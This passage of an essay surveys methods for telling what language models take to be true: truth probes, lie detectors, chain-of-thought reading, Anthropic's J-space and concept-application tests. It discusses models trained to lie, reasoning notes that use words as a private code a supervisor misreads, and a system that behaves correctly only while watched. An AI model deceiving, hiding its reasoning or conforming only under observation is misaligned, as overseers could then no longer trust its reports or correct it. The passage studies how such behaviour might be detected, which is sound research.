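The label people would most like to trust is "true", because a probe that could tell which sentences a model takes to be true might catch the model lying. But such a probe can work only if the model has some state that correlates with truth in L across many kinds of sentence. A model that produced true sentences through thousands of unrelated habits might have no such state.

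Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods. The first, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Azaria and Mitchell had 6,084 statements on six subjects. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic, and they got good results. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Then they added "not" to some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows how often the probes were right, where guessing would give about 50%.

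| Layer of the network | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six original probes did worse than chance on negated sentences, though better than a probe that ignored "not" altogether would. Such a probe would misclassify a negated sentence whenever it had classified the original correctly, so it would score about 18%. The extra training raised the scores only slightly above chance, even though it included the unnegated versions of the test sentences, along with negated sentences on the other subject.

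Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely coincided with truth in the training sentences, perhaps "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". They expected more varied training sentences to reduce the problem but not remove it, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth is already clear to them. A lie detector would often be most useful on sentences that nobody can label.

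The second method, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, needs no labels. It gives the probe a sentence and its negation, and the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each, p⁺ and p⁻. Training makes this penalty as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second pushes one of them towards zero, so the probe can't minimize the penalty by outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80%. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained this way had very low penalties but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the probes' average output was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it. A probe that detects only the word "not" can get a penalty of zero, since 1 and 0 add up to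 one whichever sentence is true.

The formula would have this weakness with any set of sentences. Let P be any property of a sentence x, such as being widely believed. Then

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

so a probe for "true and widely believed" is as consistent as a probe for truth. This is the difficulty Vera had with her log. Consistency among sentences limits what they could mean or which of them could be true, but it doesn't pick out the right answer.

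LLaMA may still have had a state for truth that the probes missed. Levinstein and Herrmann thought that models might well have beliefs, because tracking what is true could help a system predict text, but that only further research could settle the matter. In later work, which Millière and Buckner summarise, they proposed that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent, be decodable by the same method across subjects, and affect the model's output. A model that relied only on shortcuts would be most likely to fail the third test, since there would be no reason to expect a method that worked for rivers to work for tax law.

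### Lies under instruction and lies from training

Those experiments used models far smaller than today's. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, June 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Two were probes, one used the probabilities of the model's words, and the fourth was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This is some evidence against general pessimism about truth probes, and we would expect it if more capable models have a state for truth that is easier to read.

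Cooney also tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these models. A probe that works on lies told under instruction may therefore be detecting something about the instruction.

Role-play is a further complication. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tried failed to identify the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character.

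Lewis's framework helps explain what such a failure might mean. A character who believes that the earth is flat is mistaken about which world is actual, not about what "The earth is flat" means. So a probe that followed the character's beliefs could still be tracking truth in L, evaluated at the worlds that fit those beliefs. It would be useless for catching falsehoods, but it would be better evidence of a grasp of L than a probe that picked out sentences in the style of an encyclopedia. The case would be different if a model had started to use "flat" for round things. Its sentence "The earth is flat" would then be false in L but true in the model's private language, and a probe might classify it as honest.

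### Reading a model's written reasoning

Private meanings are a more practical worry when people read a model's reasoning. Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Using this text to find out why a model answered as it did assumes that the text helped to produce the answer and that the model uses its words with their ordinary English meanings.

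Suppose a model reads the instruments on the pass, writes some notes, and then chooses capes or ice spikes for the villagers. Its developers reward it only for the choice. If it writes "mip" when there is frost under a clear sky, and chooses spikes whenever it has written "mip", every choice is right, so training on that reward never corrects its use of the word. A supervisor who reads the notes in L will think the model believes something is falling. If words can borrow their meanings from the community, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, then "mip" in the notes still means that something is falling, and in that sense she has read them correctly. But she wanted to know what the note would lead the model to do, and she can't learn that from the community's meaning.

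There is good evidence that models need their notes. Millière and Buckner explain that writing out steps lets a model solve problems it cannot solve in a single pass through the network, since each step can use the result of the one before. It is less clear that the notes help because of what they mean in English. In 2025 research that they cite, the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and models sometimes did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. If nonsense can help, a token can be useful to a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning in L. The finding shows that this is possible after a certain kind of training, but not how often it happens in models that people use.

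Cooney found evidence to the contrary. A judge that read the written reasoning of the 13 trained liars reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. It could hardly have done so if the words had drifted far from their usual meanings. But Cooney chose models whose beliefs could be verified from their written reasoning, and says the result is partly an artefact of that choice. The evidence so far suggests that the words usually keep enough of their meaning to be worth reading, though nothing in the training guarantees this.

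One could test whether a particular model relies on the English meaning of its notes by editing them. If it does, replacing a word with a synonym should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing a step with its denial should change what follows. If the model uses the words as a private code, the synonym might change the answer and the denial might have no effect.

### Words a model is ready to say

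In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, identify patterns of activity that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They call these patterns collectively the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, and experiments show that the patterns affect how well the model does such tasks. Most of what the model does goes on without them. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally and grammatically but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

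The work draws on a theory of consciousness in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for report and reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on that theory, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. They discussed the results with one of the researchers while writing, and the researchers revised their report partly in response, so the commentary is informed criticism but not an independent replication.

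Evans thought that a belief can serve many projects, while the states behind our understanding of words only help us understand sentences. "France" in the J-space looks like a belief in this respect, since the model can use it for many purposes. Whatever produces fluent English looks more like the states behind our understanding of words. So if researchers found nothing in the J-space that corresponded to "ba", the model might still have a tacit grasp of "ba", because the machinery for it might lie elsewhere.

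The method also improves on ordinary labels, because the word attached to a pattern comes from what the model is disposed to output rather than from a researcher's impression of some examples. But the word doesn't show what the pattern refers to. If the model had learned a language in which "France" and "Spain" were swapped, the same method would print "France" for Spain.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

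Most people who judge a model never look inside it but give it an exam, often one written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out what this practice assumes. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant string as a valid or invalid use, and one interpretation, f*, is correct. People misunderstand a concept only in certain ways, and these interpretations, together with f*, form a set F_h. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions for which anyone whose interpretation is in F_h and who answers them all correctly must have f*.

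Suppose the only ways villagers misunderstand "ba" are to ignore it or to hear a second "ba" as emphasis. Then "ba tok" and "ba ba tok" form a keystone, because the first catches villagers who ignore "ba" and the second catches those who hear emphasis. We don't need to test villagers on a call of 21 words, because none of them would come up with L20. A network might, since nothing limits it to human mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues call a model's mistake a "potemkin" if the model has answered every question in a keystone correctly.

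They used definitions as the first test of understanding. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined by judging whether examples were genuine, producing examples under given constraints, and editing texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when writing, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

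The overall failure rates were 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the first figure so that guessing would count as 1, which means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. In another test, models had to judge whether examples they had produced were genuine. The average inconsistency score was 0.22, also doubled, so their answers were inconsistent about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as consistent as o3-mini, at 0.04, but misapplied concepts about as often as the others did, so at least some of its mistakes may come from a stable misunderstanding.

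One objection is that people do this too. Students recite definitions they cannot apply, and people who can explain the sunk cost fallacy still sit through bad films because they have paid for the ticket. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make. But they didn't measure how often people define a concept correctly and then misapply it, so we can't tell from their figures how unusual the models are.

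They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as a definition, and found that this only modestly improved the models' chances of getting ten further questions right. But even someone who is right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right on only about 60% of attempts.

Competence with most words also doesn't seem to depend on being able to define them. "Pareto optimality" is an exception, because people learn it from a definition. Hardly anyone can define "because" or "game", although every competent speaker uses these words correctly, and the visiting linguist who can define "tok" may still use it badly on the pass. The experiment shows that a model's explicit account of a word is poor evidence that it can recognise correct uses, which is a reason to test use directly. It doesn't show what produces the model's correct uses.

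### A follow-up with grid puzzles

The models in that study are now old. A follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026), tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. It used grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of verbal concepts. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* added five tasks for each of 400 puzzles. The model had to write a program for the rule, sort correct pairs from incorrect ones, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from a result to a grid that could have produced it.

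The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five of the new tasks on only 21% to 58%. Some of this drop comes from requiring five passes on the same puzzle, since a model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five on 44% of the puzzles. The models passed all five more often than would be expected from their scores on each task if the tasks were independent, because they tended to pass every task on the easy puzzles.

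The reversal in ranking is harder to explain away. MiniMax solved 73% of the ordinary puzzles and Kimi 63%, but Kimi passed all five tasks almost twice as often. An evaluator who saw only the ordinary scores would have picked the wrong model for any job that used the rules in more than one way.

Beger and colleagues also asked whether a model's mistakes followed from its own statement of the rule. They took cases where the program passed the puzzle's examples but the model got another task wrong. The wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because a program that was right everywhere could never agree with a wrong answer. The 21.1% must come mostly from programs that fit the examples but went wrong elsewhere, as L20 does, and in those cases the model was consistently following a mistaken rule. In the rest, it had written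 a rule that would have given the right answer but did not follow it.

The models did each task in a fresh conversation, so they had to work out the rule again every time. Some apparent contradictions may only mean that a model found the rule in one conversation and missed it in another. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both. If luck alone had decided which puzzles it passed, the overlap would have been about 87.

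Beger and colleagues ran most of the models at low reasoning effort and did not formally compare them with people. The puzzles also don't test the meanings of words. In language too, though, success at one use of a rule is weak evidence of success at others.

### Two systems that score 90

Systems with the same total score can also differ in which sentences they fail. Suppose two systems each correctly interpret 90 of the 100 sentences in Evans's language. One fails all ten sentences containing the name *a*, which stands for John, while the other fails ten scattered sentences with no name or predicate in common.

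The first pattern suggests that the system has a single state for *a* and that it is missing or wrong, since random failures would almost never produce this pattern. An evaluator who accepts this explanation will expect the system to fail on any future sentence about John, and to get them all right if someone corrects that state.

But the pattern doesn't prove what caused it. The system might have a list, learned from a text that never mentioned John, in which case its ten failures are as separate from one another as its 90 successes. Its developers might have blocked answers about John because he complained. In a language model, the name might split into unusual tokens. Any of these would make the system fail on the same ten sentences, but each needs a different repair.

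Scattered failures suggest a list with ten missing or faulty entries, but a compositional system that slips one time in ten would also produce them. Repeating the test would help tell the two apart, because a faulty list should fail on the same sentences again. If the failures are slips, and each sentence has a 10% chance of failing on each test, only about one of the original ten will fail the second time.

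Even repeated failures on the same sentences don't prove that there is a list. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, but that a model's knowledge of the world overrides this mechanism when it conflicts with the conclusion. If the ten sentences happened to say surprising things about people the system had read about, old associations might override a sound rule of combination on those ten alone. The evaluator could test this by changing only the people named in the sentences. Someone who saw only the score of 90 would not know that there was a pattern to investigate.

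### Teaching an eleventh name

A better test is to teach the system one new sentence and then test it on related sentences it wasn't taught. The evaluator introduces an eleventh name, *k*, and tells the system only that *Fk* means that Kate is bald. She then gives it some facts about Kate and asks whether each of the nine other sentences about her is true. A system with states for its words should get all nine right immediately, while one that merely adds *Fk* to a list can only guess, and would get all nine right about once in 512 attempts.

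The name should be invented, so that the system can't rely on anything it has read. It also helps to repeat the test from the beginning with *k* standing for somebody else. If the nine answers change to suit the new person, they depend on the lesson. The evaluator should also check the original 100 sentences afterwards, since a lesson that spread to *a* and *b* would be as bad as one that didn't spread at all.

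Passing the test rules out a plain list, but it doesn't establish that the system has one state per word. A system could store all 100 sentences separately and still pass perfectly. When it meets *Gk*, it could look up *Ga*, find "John is happy", and replace John with Kate. An evaluator could detect this by changing only the system's entry for *Ga* to "John is tired". The answer for *Gk* would then change too, but the answer for *Gb* would not. In a system with one state for *G*, the answers for *Gk* and *Gb* would either both change or both stay the same.

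What the test measures also depends on where the evaluator puts the lesson. If she puts it in the prompt, a language model can write out that *k* is Kate and that *G* means happy, then work through the nine sentences as a student would. That is a real ability, and for some purposes the only one that matters, but the model might retain nothing from the lesson in the next conversation. If she trains the model on the sentence instead, she is testing whether one change to its stored states affects the other nine. Networks already use familiar words in new positions very well, so a pass on the prompt version should be no surprise. A failure on the training version might only mean that one example was too little training.

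### When conformity is enough

An evaluator might reply that she doesn't care what goes on inside the system. If it has to relay the weather in calls of one or two words, she can check every call. In Evans's language she can check all 100 sentences, and after that the system can go wrong only by a slip. A complete list of short calls would even serve the village better than Ada does, because her switch sticks at one "ba" in a hundred.

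When there are too many sentences to check, she can check a random sample. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions can be expected to score about 95% on other questions from the same source, whether or not it understands them. Similarly, hospitals can use a program that sorts X-rays even though nobody thinks it understands vision.

Language models may also be useful to science without grasping what sentences mean. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, argues that a language model can serve as a scientific model of a public language, the language a community shares, even if it is a poor model of what happens in a speaker's head. He accepts that learning from hundreds of billions of tokens is nothing like how a child learns. A linguist who wants to know how English speakers use "livid" might still learn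 a good deal from such a system.

This is a strong case wherever the sentences in use resemble those in the test, but it requires large samples when mistakes are serious. About 300 correct answers in a row give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a hundred times. Getting the same confidence that it fails less than once in ten thousand takes about 30,000.

No sample is large enough if the source of the sentences changes. The villagers might start to make longer calls, or a smuggler might try different calls until the relay gets one wrong. One reason Davies and colleagues give for looking inside models is that a finite test can reveal only the kinds of failure somebody thought to include. They expect a model that relies on the features that matter to hold up better when its inputs change. An evaluator who knew how the system works still wouldn't be certain, but she would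 know which untested sentences to worry about.

She also needs more than conformity if the meanings may change. If the village decides that "tok" will cover high wind as well as frost, someone has to correct the relay. If the relay works from a list, every old entry that contains "tok" must be corrected separately, and any of them could be done wrong. A perfect score from last year doesn't show whether the corrections are right.

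The hardest case is a system that has some reason to conform only while people are watching. A lookout who wants the pass to herself can call correctly for as long as the villagers check, so a record of correct calls doesn't show what she will do when nobody else is around. An evaluator with this worry has to look for some other sign of what the system takes to be true, in its activity or in its notes. This requires the assumptions about labels, probes and private meanings that the evaluator had hoped to avoid. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.
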